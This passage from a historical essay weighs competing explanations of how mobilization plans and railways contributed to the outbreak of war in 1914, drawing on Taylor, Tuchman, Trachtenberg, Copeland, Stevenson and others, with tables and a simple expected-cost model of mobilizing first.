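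The World Socialist Movement's reviewer objected that Taylor described how the war began without explaining why the powers had built such armies, and that a war could hardly be an accident if Germany had planned since 1892 to knock out France. The objection about the armies is fair, because Taylor's five steps begin with the armies already in place. The one about Germany is weaker, because every general staff plans for wars that its government may never fight, and an 1892 plan for fighting France does not show that anyone decided in 1914 to do so. The plan does show that any war between Germany and Russia was likely to involve France.

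The armies of 1914 were supposed to keep the peace by making war too dangerous, but in Taylor's view they "carried the nations to war by their own weight". He wrote in the 1969 book that "the deterrent failed to deter" and that there was a contemporary moral in this for readers who liked to find one. Most readers then would have thought of nuclear weapons.

### Tuchman, and those who made the excuse before her

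Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), an American bestseller about the first month of the war, had already given a similar account. Tuchman wrote that the heads of state, appalled when they reached the brink, tried to back away, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". In her account the leaders see the danger but cannot escape it, while in Taylor's they mostly do not see it until their threats have gone wrong.

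Tuchman's most dramatic example is the afternoon of 1 August, when the Kaiser believed that Britain had offered to keep France out of the war. He wanted to send the whole army east against Russia, but Moltke told him that nobody could alter the plan. But she also reports that General Hermann von Staabs argued in 1925 that Germany could have had four of its seven armies in the east by 15 August. In any case, she found it hard to believe that Germany would have held back from attacking France, so her account depends on how German commanders habitually thought as well as on the railways.

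Neither writer invented the idea that leaders had lost control. Engelhart, in *The war that ended peace*, quotes David Lloyd George, a member of the British cabinet in 1914 and later prime minister, who recalled that the nations had "slithered over the brink" without apprehension or dismay. He did not mention trains in that sentence, and Taylor gave this vague picture a mechanism. Engelhart's article is about a book by the historian Margaret MacMillan, Lloyd George's great-granddaughter, who rejects the idea that the war was inevitable.

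Before the fighting started, governments had ready the related excuse that the other side had forced them to act. Notes from the French cabinet meeting of 30 July, quoted by Trachtenberg, recommend letting the Germans put themselves in the wrong for the sake of public opinion. According to Fischer, German leaders preferred to wait for Russia to mobilize first so they could blame it for the war. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) notes that political concerns shaped the debate from the outset.

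In 1923 General Serge Dobrorolsky, who had headed the Russian army's mobilization section, wrote that the war was "already a decided thing" after his government's decisions of 24 July. He thought the telegrams that followed between Russia and Germany were only for show. His account resembles the timetable thesis in treating the later diplomacy as irrelevant. But ministers made those decisions before any country had mobilized, so if he was right, the war began with a choice. Trachtenberg thinks Dobrorolsky's statement is perhaps too extreme.

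### Why the view appealed to people

Trachtenberg says claims like Tuchman's were popular because they tended to let the political leaders of every country "off the hook". Lloyd George had an obvious interest in such an account. So did Germany, which after the war put great effort into attacking the "war guilt" clause of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty that blamed it for the war. If nobody had chosen the war, Germany was no guiltier than anyone else. The view also suited people who wanted France and Germany to reconcile. RealClearBooks recounts that French and German historians met and agreed that school textbooks should not blame one country more than another.

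Other people had better motives. International School History's *World War One* describes how writers between the wars looked for the causes of war in general so that they could remove them. A faulty mobilization system is a more hopeful cause to find than human wickedness, because governments can agree to change a system. The National Interest's *The Great War* says the idea that the war was a ghastly accident was popular in Britain and the United States in those years, and that the suggested causes included capitalism, militarism and the arms race.

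The same article calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. This is quite possible, because a leader who believes that military schedules dragged Europe into war will probably take care to keep control of his own forces and leave time to negotiate. Those precautions are sensible whether or not the belief about 1914 is true, so the story's usefulness is little evidence of its accuracy.

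### A strong form and a weak form

People who discuss the timetable thesis often switch between two versions of it. In the strong version, leaders had no real choice once the great powers began general mobilization. In the weak version, they could still have stopped, but their choices were narrowing quickly and each delay might leave them at a serious disadvantage if war came anyway.

Taylor often used the language of the strong form. In a passage that Derrick quotes, he wrote that once the wagons and carriages had started they must roll "remorselessly and inevitably" to their destination. Derrick takes this to mean that nobody could stop a plan once it was in motion, or else the whole process would unravel and an opportunity would be lost. That is different from inevitability, because a leader who can stop the trains by giving up a military opportunity has a choice, although it may be a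 very unpleasant one.

Ham holds the weak form on this point. He writes that the trains were difficult to stop once they were on their way, "though not technically impossible". His reason is that their departure would set the enemy's trains moving too. That would be a reason to fear stopping even if the railways could easily have reversed every train.

The leaders' responsibility depends on which form is true. If the strong form is true, a wiser Tsar or Kaiser could not have prevented the war after the general mobilizations began, though he could still have acted differently earlier in July or asked for better plans in peacetime. If only the weak form is true, a leader willing to accept some military risk might have prevented the war even on 1 August. The weak form is enough to support Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that the railways were a "contributing factor", but their description of decisions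 as "all-or-nothing" comes from the strong form.

Four factual claims support the strong form, and each rules out a way leaders might have avoided a general war. The weak form could still be true if some of these claims are false, as long as the alternatives were slow, risky or badly prepared.

- **Russia could not mobilize partially.** If it could have mobilized against Austria-Hungary alone, the Tsar had a way to support Serbia that was less threatening to Germany.
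- **Germany had only one plan.** If it had a usable plan for fighting mainly in the east, a war with Russia did not have to begin with an attack on France.
- **The German plan could not be turned east.** If the General Staff could have redirected the army on 1 August, Moltke's answer to the Kaiser was a refusal rather than a statement of fact.
- **Mobilization could not be stopped.** If armies could mobilize, wait and then stand down, governments still had time to negotiate after they had given their orders.

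## Second view: leaders knew what mobilization meant and chose it

Taylor's explanation depends on leaders not understanding what their own armies would do. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91) that statesmen knew general mobilization meant war, so whoever ordered it was choosing war or at least accepting a high risk of it. He also denied that control passed from ministers to generals in the last days of July.

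Trachtenberg returned to the subject in the 2017 debate published by Jervis and colleagues. Another participant, the historian Stephen Schuker, credits Trachtenberg's earlier work with showing that "systemic" explanations of the war do not fit the facts. By "systemic" he means based on relations between states rather than on the decisions of one powerful state. The structural reading of 1914 is one of these explanations, so if Schuker is right, the AI writers chose a poor example.

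### What the leaders knew

The best evidence that leaders knew what mobilization meant concerns Germany. About a week before Russia's general mobilization, Bethmann Hollweg predicted that if war came, it would come from a Russian mobilization that left no time for negotiations. He said Germany could hardly go on talking then, because "we have to strike immediately in order to have any chance of winning". So the chancellor knew, at least in outline, what the General Staff's plan would require of him. Sir Edward Grey also knew that by waiting Germany would lose what he called "the advantage of time".

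Trachtenberg checked the minutes behind a well-known quotation that seems to contradict this view and found that Fritz Fischer had misread them. In Fischer's version, Bethmann told Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia's mobilization could not be compared with a western one and that Russia did not want war. If Bethmann believed this, Germany could have kept negotiating after Russia's general mobilization and had no need to attack. Other historians, including Volker Berghahn and Niall Ferguson, relied on the passage. According to Trachtenberg, Bethmann was talking about Russia's partial mobilization, because Berlin did not hear of the general one until the next morning. He was also summarizing the opinion of the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, who had told the German ambassador on 29 July that the Russian army could stay under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier.

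Sazonov's remark is also awkward for Trachtenberg. If the Russian army could mobilize and wait, Russian mobilization meant war only because of how Germany would respond, so a Russian minister had to know something about German plans to foresee the effect of his own order. Trachtenberg's main evidence that the Russians did know is their secrecy. They tried to hide their pre-mobilization measures, which they could have taken openly if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy's fears while preparations went ahead. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French advised the Russians to say that they were slowing down for the sake of peace, but to continue their preparations.

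This shows that the Russians expected Germany to react if it found out. It is weaker evidence that they expected war within two days, since a government may also hide its preparations to keep a rival from copying them. The evidence therefore better supports the milder version of Trachtenberg's claim, that Russia's leaders knowingly accepted a serious risk of war.

### Who was in control

German generals pressed hard for mobilization at the end of July, but on Fischer's account Bethmann and the Foreign Office made them wait until Russia could take the blame. The civilians accepted some military disadvantage for this political gain, which they could hardly have done if the generals had been in charge. Dale Copeland, a political scientist who also took part in the 2017 debate, adds that when the civilian leaders decided to declare war on Russia, Moltke was the only soldier they told beforehand,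 which outraged the others.

Fischer thought the generals cared only about keeping to their timetable. Trachtenberg prefers the work of Ulrich Trumpener, who showed in 1976 how much German intelligence had learned about Russia's preparations. The generals' demands look more like a response to that intelligence than an attempt to keep to a schedule.

In Russia the war minister, General Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings but informally let Sazonov know how weak the army was. He seems to have felt that the political mood required tough talk, which is nearly the reverse of a general dragging reluctant politicians into war.

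A remark Bethmann made at the same meeting on 30 July appears to count against Trachtenberg. He said that every government wanted peace, "but control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". Trachtenberg quotes this to show that Bethmann was unhappy about the prospect of war. But Bethmann, the head of the German government, was also saying that he had lost control of events, and he did not yet know of Russia's general mobilization. He may have been preparing an excuse. More likely, he still controlled what Germany did but could no longer control how Austria-Hungary and Russia would respond. A minister in that position has full authority over his generals, but every order he could give may still be seriously dangerous.

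### Did mobilization cut short a settlement?

Trachtenberg calls the claim that Russia's general mobilization cut short a settlement "largely correct", but he sees a problem of endogeneity. In a causal argument, this means that something treated as independent is partly a product of the thing it is supposed to be independent of. Here the negotiations were partly a product of the military measures that ended them. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

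1. Until 29 July Germany supported a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and showed little interest in a compromise, because its leaders thought Russia was bluffing.
2. Russia's military measures were dangerous, and this made them convincing. A gesture that carried no risk would have told Germany very little about how far Russia would go.
3. The partial mobilization ended the belief in a bluff, and in his message to Vienna on the night of 29-30 July Bethmann refused to let Germany be dragged "into a world conflagration".
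4. The same measures also gave Germany a reason to fight. If Russia was already this hostile, Germany might do better to have the war now than to wait until its own position was worse.
5. Nobody could have said in advance which effect would be stronger. Bethmann felt both that night, and after Russia's general mobilization the second one won.

Without the military pressure of the mobilizations, Germany would probably have gone on supporting Austria-Hungary's local war, and there would have been few serious talks to interrupt. The negotiations of 30 July are therefore not proof that Europe would have stayed at peace if no one had mobilized. Trachtenberg borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's phrase for crises of this kind, a "competition in risk taking".

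This argument is persuasive about the military pressure as a whole, but less so about its last stage. Partial mobilization had already changed Bethmann's mind when Russia ordered general mobilization, on the afternoon of the day he wrote to Vienna, so the second order wasn't needed to move him. Trachtenberg could reply that fear of the next step kept Bethmann interested in a compromise. Even so, Russia could have maintained the threat of general mobilization for a few more days without ordering it, provided that its army could safely wait.

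The partial mobilization may also have done less to alarm Bethmann than Trachtenberg claims. On 29 July Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain would probably intervene in a continental war. Bethmann had to deal with both pieces of news within a few hours, and either could have alarmed him. If Grey's warning mattered more, a diplomatic threat could have had the same effect without any army mobilizing.

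It is also uncertain how close the governments were to an agreement. On 27 July Sazonov spoke of building "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary and of giving Serbia a deserved lesson without harming its sovereign rights, but at about the same time he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. Grey went furthest, promising on 29 July that Austria-Hungary could have every possible satisfaction and that Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent. Luigi Albertini, an Italian who wrote a three-volume history of the war's origins, admired Grey's last proposals but thought he should have made them six or seven days earlier. More time would have given the diplomats a chance, though nobody had yet shown that Austria-Hungary and Serbia could both accept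 the same terms.

### Fischer: the mobilization as a pretext

Fischer thought the negotiations mattered little because Germany did not want them to succeed. In *War of Illusions* (1969) he argued that the German government had decided by early July to use the assassination for a war against France and Russia. On this view, Germany would have gone to war even without Russia's general mobilization. Imanuel Geiss, his assistant and follower, called it a "technical blunder" for Russia to mobilize first, because this allowed Germany to present itself as the victim.

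Part of the evidence for this view is the mood in Berlin when the news came. An admiral wrote in his diary that the government had managed brilliantly to make Germany look like the side under attack, and a Bavarian officer saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the War Ministry. Trachtenberg points out that a Russian attaché in Paris noticed "unconcealed joy" among French staff officers on 30 July, so cheerful officers are poor evidence that their government had planned a war. Germany's leaders were gloomier. Moltke wrote on 28 July of a war that would destroy civilization in most of Europe for decades, and two days later the Kaiser complained that a net had suddenly fallen over Germany's head.

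Fischer also claimed that German leaders decided on war as early as December 1912, at a meeting where Moltke called for it and the navy asked for more time. Nearly all historians have given up this claim. In 1988 Fischer denied ever making it, although it is plainly in his book.

Schuker defends Fischer in the same debate and considers the mistakes Trachtenberg found small for a scholar who had worked through a huge mass of newly opened archives in difficult conditions. But the misreading of Bethmann's remarks on 30 July matters for the question of mobilization, because it reversed the chancellor's apparent view of whether Germany could wait.

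### Copeland's rankings

Copeland agrees with Fischer that Germany's rulers wanted war, but rejects his idea that they wanted it to escape class conflict at home. He criticizes Trachtenberg on the grounds that we learn little from a government's willingness to fight until we know what it would have preferred instead. Building on work by the political scientist Jack Levy, he lists five ways the crisis could have ended: the status quo, a negotiated peace, a war confined to the Balkans, a continental war fought with the support of a state's allies, and a continental war fought without it. He then asks how each government ranked these outcomes.

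| State | According to | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Trachtenberg, as Copeland reads him | Local war; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
| Germany | Copeland | Continental war with allies; local war; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war without allies |
| France and Russia | Trachtenberg, as Copeland reads him | Negotiated peace; status quo; local war; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
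| France | Copeland | Status quo; negotiated peace; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |

In the first ranking Germany is playing "chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both would rather swerve than crash, so a crash needs further explanation, such as mistrust or lack of time. In Copeland's ranking Germany is in "deadlock", because it prefers war to any deal. He attributes this preference to fear of Russia's future strength. On this view, mobilization schedules could affect when and how the war began, but they could not be the reason for it. Copeland therefore regards the long dispute over who mobilized first as a distraction.

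Copeland bases his ranking largely on two changes in German behaviour that he thinks other accounts cannot explain. One is that Germany restrained Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia in 1912 and 1913 but urged it to attack in July 1914. He concludes that Germany was not ready for a continental war in the earlier crisis and was ready by 1914. The moderator of *Beginning the Great War*, a panel discussion with Mulligan, Otte and Röhl (2014), also noted that the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war. The contrast needs an explanation, but a greater willingness to risk war would explain it just as well as a desire for war.

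The other change came on 1 August, when Germany declared war on Russia although it expected weeks to pass before it fought the Russian army. Copeland thinks it did so to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching an agreement. This is his strongest point, since the declaration had no obvious military use and made Germany look like the aggressor. His other evidence is weaker. The British ambassador in Russia heard, only secondhand, that a German official feared Russia would accept the ultimatum. On 8 July Bethmann told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente. Copeland takes "still" to mean that this was only the second-best result, but one word in a diary is weak support for that reading.

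Trachtenberg can cite a record of a meeting on 5 July, at which the Kaiser and his advisers expected Russia to stay out if Austria-Hungary acted quickly. People who believed this could support Austria-Hungary without choosing a continental war. Copeland replies with a letter of February 1913 in which Bethmann told the Austrians that Russia could hardly stand by while they attacked Serbia. But Bethmann was trying to restrain Austria-Hungary at the time, so he had reason to exaggerate.

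The night of 29-30 July ought to decide between the two rankings, because a government that preferred war to any settlement would not tell its ally to accept one. Copeland and Schuker regard Germany's delays as attempts to shift the blame. Copeland's account could also fit a sincere message to Vienna. He leaves British intervention out of his five outcomes to keep things simple, but Grey's warning had just made it more likely, and a Germany that wanted to fight France and Russia might still have preferred peace to fighting Britain too.

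*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) takes a position between the two, describing Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk". The chancellor backed a local war that Austria-Hungary could win, and accepted the danger of a continental one in the hope of splitting the Entente. This explains his encouragement of Austria-Hungary in early July and his alarm at the end of the month, but not why Germany declared war on Russia so hastily.

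Trachtenberg thinks French leaders also reasoned that war now was better than war later. He finds it revealing that on 6 August President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation. By then German troops were in Belgium. Copeland seems right that such statements show how the French wanted to fight a war they thought unavoidable, and are little evidence of whether they would have chosen one in June. Schuker adds that the people who talked this way in France and Russia were mostly soldiers, who had little power there.

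As Mulligan notes, no consensus about the war's origins has lasted long. Geiss wrote in 1972 that Germany's leading part was "no longer deniable", and in 2014 a reviewer of six new books found Fischer's thesis "almost dead". The dispute affects whether the example meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, under which a risk is structural if it would have stayed about the same had one party behaved differently. If Copeland is right, a German government with other preferences would have prevented the war in 1914. If Trachtenberg is right, the result is less clear, because several governments were taking risks at once.

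### Why knowledge does not remove pressure

Leaders may know that a step means war and take it anyway because waiting looks worse. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Understanding the situation perfectly doesn't help them. Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 debate, explains the game on the first day of his world politics course, and he says a student occasionally asks who put the people in this situation.

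In July, Bethmann predicted that Russian mobilization would bring war because Germany could not risk waiting. He therefore knew what mobilization meant and saw the time pressure it created. Trachtenberg disagrees with Taylor and Tuchman about whether leaders were ignorant or had lost control of their armies, but he does not deny that time mattered. His evidence undermines the strong form of the timetable thesis but leaves the weak form largely intact. It is also compatible with structural risk, which does not depend on leaders being incompetent.

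Moltke, for example, knew the danger and went ahead. *Kriegsursachen und Kriegsausbruch 1914* (2020) follows the historian Jörn Leonhard in holding that on 1 August Moltke had no choice but to begin the great war in the west, although he knew it would not end in a German victory by Christmas. "No choice" is too strong, because he could have advised the Kaiser to wait and accept a worse military position. But his pessimism makes the pressure to hurry harder to understand. Germany was hurrying to protect a chance of quick victory, yet the historian Stig Förster found that some General Staff studies had judged it impossible to surround and destroy the French army as the plan intended.

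Van Evera (1984) offers a partial explanation. He argues that Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. Moltke did not expect a short war, and Bethmann had told the German parliament in 1913 that a world war would bring unimaginable misery. Both still feared letting the other side get ready first. Ministers could correctly foresee what mobilization would lead to and still overestimate what they would lose by waiting.

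## Third view: railways changed the incentives, over years and over days

On a third view of 1914, the timetables did not force anyone into war, but the railways helped determine how much a country would lose by waiting. A minister could overestimate that loss and still be right that there would be one. The historian David Stevenson's 1999 article on the railway race before the war, *War by timetable?*, adds a question mark to Taylor's phrase. In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Stevenson (2016) treats railways as part of a wider competition between armies. He concludes that this arms race and the accompanying shift in the military balance were necessary but not sufficient for the war, and that they help explain why it came when it did.

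### The railway race

In the west, governments did much of the strategic building decades before 1914. When France went to war with Prussia in 1870, the French army mobilized slowly and the stations near the frontier were in chaos. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, describes how the French government responded in the late 1870s with a plan that included nearly 8,000 kilometres of line to serve as a covert network of military connections. Stevenson thinks France may have matched or overtaken Germany in transport capacity by 1890. French construction then slowed, from an average of 1,128 kilometres a year in the early 1880s to 322 between 1893 and 1906.

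By 1914 Germany and France could concentrate their armies at about the same speed, and neither could get much faster. Around 1912 the French general staff believed that improvements to France's railway lines had put the French army one or two days ahead of the German army.

The east had much more room for change. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and for several years afterwards the Russian army was in no condition to fight a European war. Good harvests from 1909 refilled the treasury, and the government spent much of the money on rearmament. Russia's railways were still inadequate. Only 27 per cent of Russian lines had two tracks, against 38 per cent in Germany and 43 per cent in France, according to Ham.

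The best figures for the Russian lines come from reports by French officers stationed in Russia, which Luntinen found in the French military archives (*French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, 1984). Eight lines led from the interior to the western frontier. The single-track line from St Petersburg through Riga could carry 14 military trains a day, and each of the three double-track lines to Warsaw could carry 32. A Russian corps needed about 130 trains, so it occupied a double-track line for four days or a single-track line for more than nine. With only eight lines, several corps had to take turns on each.

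Russia did better against Austria-Hungary, which could send far fewer trains a day to their common front. But the French cared mainly about the German front. They expected Germany to attack them first with nearly its whole army, and they wanted Russia to attack early enough to prevent this. In 1912 their general staff wanted Russia to add a second track to two of the eight lines, which it expected to save four days, and to lay four tracks on short stretches near Warsaw and Brest. It also wanted Russia to convert the lines west of the Vistula from the European to the wider Russian gauge, so that Russian trains could support an advance towards Germany. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, took the staff's notes on these changes to St Petersburg that August and discussed them with the Tsar.

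Russia did not have the money, so France lent it. In the 1913 negotiations, France offered about 500 million francs a year on condition that Russia build 5,330 kilometres of strategic lines within four years. Russia also planned about the same length of commercial lines, and the whole programme was to cost about 2,500 million francs over five or six years. (Luntinen also gives the annual loan as 400 to 500 million roubles, but only francs fit that total.) Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister and finance minister, had expected a few short military lines. He tried to replace some of the new ones with lines more useful to the economy, but Russia needed the loan.

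The two governments concluded their agreement in December 1913. According to Stevenson, by 1917-18 it would have let Russia carry its mobilized divisions to the frontier up to 30 per cent faster. At that speed, a movement that had taken 20 days would take a little over 15. In reply, Germany considered its own railway programme, and Austria-Hungary considered new lines in Bosnia, where it felt exposed to Serbia.

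### What existed in July 1914

Most of this was still only planned when the war began. The table, based on Luntinen and Stevenson, separates the finished work from the plans.

| Project | State in July 1914 |
|---|---|
| Second track on the line from Orel to Warsaw | Finished by August 1913 |
| Four tracks on the approach to Brest | Finished by August 1913 |
| The 5,330 kilometres of strategic line in Russia | Agreed, due by 1917-18 |
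| New line from Ryazan through Tula to Warsaw | Part of the 1913 programme |
| Second tracks on three other lines, including the one through Kiev to Kovel | Requested by the French and Russian chiefs of staff in August 1913 |
| German trunk lines towards the east | Planned |
| Expansion of the Russian army from 27 to 33 corps in Europe | One new corps formed |

Russia could mobilize faster in 1914 than five years earlier, but much of the improvement came from reorganization. In 1910 the army adopted a territorial system, in which units drew their reservists from the surrounding area and so reached war strength sooner. Stevenson thinks this reform has the best claim to have started the pre-war arms race on land. The army also moved some of its peacetime garrisons back from the frontier at the same time and kept a cautious war plan until 1912, so the reform was not especially aggressive. Staff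 officers in Berlin and Vienna, however, paid more attention to the faster mobilization.

Russia could also gain about a week by changing its plan, without waiting for the new railways. French officers had estimated that Russia could not begin its offensive before the twenty-third day of mobilization. In August 1913 General Yakov Zhilinsky, the Russian chief of staff, promised to attack Germany immediately after the fifteenth day. He planned to have eight or nine corps near the German frontier by then and was willing to start without the rest.

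Some foreign observers doubted that the Russians could keep even to their existing schedules. When a Bulgarian officer predicted that the Russians would finish concentrating their troops on the seventeenth day, his British colleague Alfred Knox replied that the Bulgarian had not allowed for "the stupidity and want of business capacity of the military and railway staffs". The railways also lacked capacity in peacetime. 1914-1918-online reports that they failed to move 6.8 per cent of the mining industry's freight in the second half of 1913 and 7.7 per cent in the first half of 1914.

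Finished and planned railway lines created different incentives. The tracks Russia planned to lay by 1917 could give Germany a reason to prefer a war in 1914 to one in 1917. They gave it no reason to hurry by hours or days, because they could not carry soldiers to the frontier in August 1914. The pressure to act within days had to come from the lines, schedules and plans already in use.

### The incentive over years

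A state begins a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over the coming years. German leaders had detailed reasons to expect this. In March 1914 Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg that the German army was in a relatively strong position. It had already completed most of its 1913 expansion, while the French army was full of new conscripts because France had just lengthened military service from two years to three. By 1916 those conscripts would be trained soldiers. Belgium was strengthening the garrisons of Liège and Namur, two fortresses that Germany needed to capture quickly. By 1917 Russia would have a peacetime army of 1.7 million, up from 1.28 million, and soon afterwards it would have the railways to move it.

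Stevenson cites two letters from Moltke to Bethmann, dated 15 December 1913 and 11 July 1914, on the Franco-Russian railway agreement and the faster transport it promised. Moltke sent the second letter two weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo. The General Staff had also produced a paper called "The Growing Power of Russia" on 4 July. The chancellor was therefore hearing about Russia's future strength while he was deciding how far to support Austria-Hungary. This is contemporary evidence for the preventive motive, but it does not prove that he acted on the warnings, since generals routinely warn about the growth of other armies.

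Germany would also have found it hard to keep up by spending more. It had paid for the 1913 expansion with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes in parliament, and another round would have been politically very difficult. Russia, France and Britain could raise money more easily. Luntinen writes that Germany could see it had to fight in 1914, if ever, to have a chance of winning a two-front war.

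Railways were only part of what worried the Germans. The powers were competing mainly in trained men, and equipment of all kinds probably made up less than a quarter of continental army budgets. But railways determined how soon those men could reach the front. The journey from Kazan to Warsaw took eight days, and a conscript could not threaten East Prussia while he was still in Kazan waiting for a free line. New tracks therefore made new recruits more dangerous, and new recruits made new tracks more dangerous.

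Stephen Schuker rejects this account of German motives in the debate that Jervis and colleagues published. He argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways, and that a state cannot call a war "preventive" by conjuring up a vague threat at some unknown time. Jervis replies that German fears of a rearmed Russia do not look unreasonable. Schuker is right that the Germans knew more about Russia's future capabilities than about its intentions, and this weakens any attempt to justify a German attack. It is a weaker objection to explaining such an attack as preventive war, because leaders also act on exaggerated fears.

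Stevenson is more cautious than Fischer. He finds no conclusive evidence that Germany built up its army in order to provoke a general war, although he thinks its leaders had considered that option since at least 1912. He thinks the changing balance made them more willing to take a risk when a crisis came, even if they had not chosen the date in advance.

The preventive incentive explains why Germany might have wanted war sooner, but not why France and Russia refused to back down. If time favoured them, they had good reason to give way in July 1914 and deal with Germany from a stronger position three years later. Stevenson suggests that they had become strong enough to risk a war, which neither could have done a few years before. Poincaré may also have feared that the newly elected French parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn. If so, he too had reason to think his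 country's position might decline.

Two earlier arms races help show how much the railways contributed. In 1870 Moltke's uncle, Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, thought Prussia should fight France at once rather than wait for the French to recruit more men and modernize their weapons. War followed within weeks. The competition between 1887 and 1893 also involved army bills and diplomatic crises, but it ended in a fairly stable balance at a higher level of preparation. Stevenson thinks an arms race becomes dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other. This agrees with Mitchell's conclusion that railways sped up the competition between states but did not lead directly to war.

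### The incentive over days

Pre-emption means acting first because the other side seems about to act within days or hours. Van Evera counts mobilizing first as well as attacking first, provided that mobilization sets off events that lead to war. He says a state gains an advantage by moving first only if it can act at least partly in secret, its head start changes the ratio of forces, and the new ratio allows it to take or hold more territory.

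The railways affected the second condition most. Under the Russian plan of 1912, as the French knew it, infantry divisions would reach the two western fronts on the following schedule. The last column shows the average number of divisions due to arrive each day since the previous row.

| Day | Infantry divisions in place | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.5 | |
| 12 | 28.5 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 38.5 | 3.3 |
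| 20 | 46.5 | 1.6 |
| 26 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| 36 | 54.5 | 0.3 |

A one-day head start was worth almost four divisions between the eighth and twelfth days, but less than a third of a division after the twenty-sixth. If the same army had taken twice as long to arrive, each day's lead would have been worth about half as much. Faster railways on both sides can therefore increase the disadvantage of being second, even if neither side ends up faster than the other.

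Luntinen describes the planners' "obsession with the n-th day". Joffre told Zhilinsky in 1913 that the French would complete their concentration on the tenth day and attack on the eleventh, and the two men agreed that an early decisive victory was essential. Luntinen thinks this obsession explains why soldiers on both sides were so impatient with diplomacy in July 1914. He also says the soldiers "wrenched the decision from the diplomatists", which is harder to accept after Trachtenberg's evidence that civilians kept control in Germany.

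Bethmann's prediction that Germany would have to strike immediately after a Russian mobilization is the clearest sign that a German leader reasoned this way. Moltke's memorandum of 28 July also suggests it. Copeland believes that France and Russia mobilized pre-emptively, because they thought war was coming within days, but that Germany wanted the war for preventive rather than pre-emptive reasons.

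Mobilization was hard to hide, which limited what anyone could gain from surprise. French officers expected every Russian reservist to have seen the call-up by the second day at the latest, so a general mobilization could surprise Germany by a day or two at most. At the rates in the table, that was worth perhaps four to eight divisions out of more than fifty. Russia could gain more from its pre-mobilization measures, which were easier to hide, though German intelligence detected those too. The advantage looks too small by itself to justify starting a European war.

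### An illustration

A simple calculation shows how the disadvantage of mobilizing second affects a government's decision. Suppose the government must either mobilize now or wait. If it mobilizes and its rival was not going to, it incurs a needless cost, C. If it waits and its rival mobilizes first, it suffers a loss, L. Let p be the probability that the rival will mobilize first, and assume that the government loses nothing if it mobilizes when its rival was going to.

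1. Mobilizing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C.
2. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L.
3. Mobilizing is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

In an invented example, C is 60 and L is 40. The threshold is then 60/100, or 0.6, so the government should mobilize only if it thinks the chance of its rival moving first is higher than that. If L rises to 240, the threshold falls to 60/300, or 0.2. A government that puts the chance at 0.3 should wait in the first case and mobilize in the second, even if its leaders are equally calm and well informed in both.

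The effect can also reinforce itself. If each government knows that the other's threshold has dropped to 0.2, each has reason to raise its own estimate of p, possibly above its own threshold.

C was much larger for Germany than for Russia, because a needless German mobilization was likely to mean a needless war. With C at 960 and L at 240, the threshold is 0.8. The preventive incentive lowers C, because a government that expects to fight in 1917 anyway, on worse terms, will regard a war in 1914 as less of a loss. If C falls to 360, the threshold falls to 0.6. A government that prefers war now, as Copeland believes Germany did, has a C of zero or less and will mobilize whatever it expects its rival to do. The speed of the trains in July then makes no difference to its choice, although fear of Russia's future railways may have helped create the preference.

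The calculation leaves out a lot. Governments in July 1914 had more than two options, and pre-mobilization measures let them reduce L without incurring all of C. No one knew the true size of L, so leaders acted on beliefs about it that could be wrong.

### Did railways help the attacker or the defender?

Van Evera's claim that railways strengthened defenders is an objection to this reasoning. If he is right, a country that mobilized second could usually have held its ground, so L was small and the urgency of July 1914 came from mistaken beliefs.

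The first part of this view has good support. Attacking troops had to march once they left their own railways, while retreating defenders moved closer to working lines and fresh reserves. Defenders could also wreck the track. In 1890 the Russian chief of staff, Nikolai Obruchev, told the French that if most of the German army came east, his forces in Poland would delay it by destroying every railway, town and village in its way. German trains also could not run on Russian track until engineers had changed the gauge.

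The war of 1870 supports the opposite view. Railways helped the German states assemble so quickly that they outnumbered the French by two to one in the opening battles. In 1862 the French engineer Pierre Charié-Marsaines had warned that railways were giving Germany the means to wage an offensive war against France. The two cases are compatible, since railways could help an attacker who was ready well before his opponent and then help the defender once both armies were in place. By 1914 neither France nor Germany could expect to repeat the German success of 1870 by mobilizing faster than the other, but Germany could still mobilize much faster than Russia.

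Van Evera blames a "cult of the offensive" for the mistaken beliefs. One of his examples is Ferdinand Foch, a French military theorist and later a marshal, who claimed to show mathematically that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000. Foch ignored that the ratio stays at two to one, and that the defenders can shoot from behind cover at men running towards them in the open.

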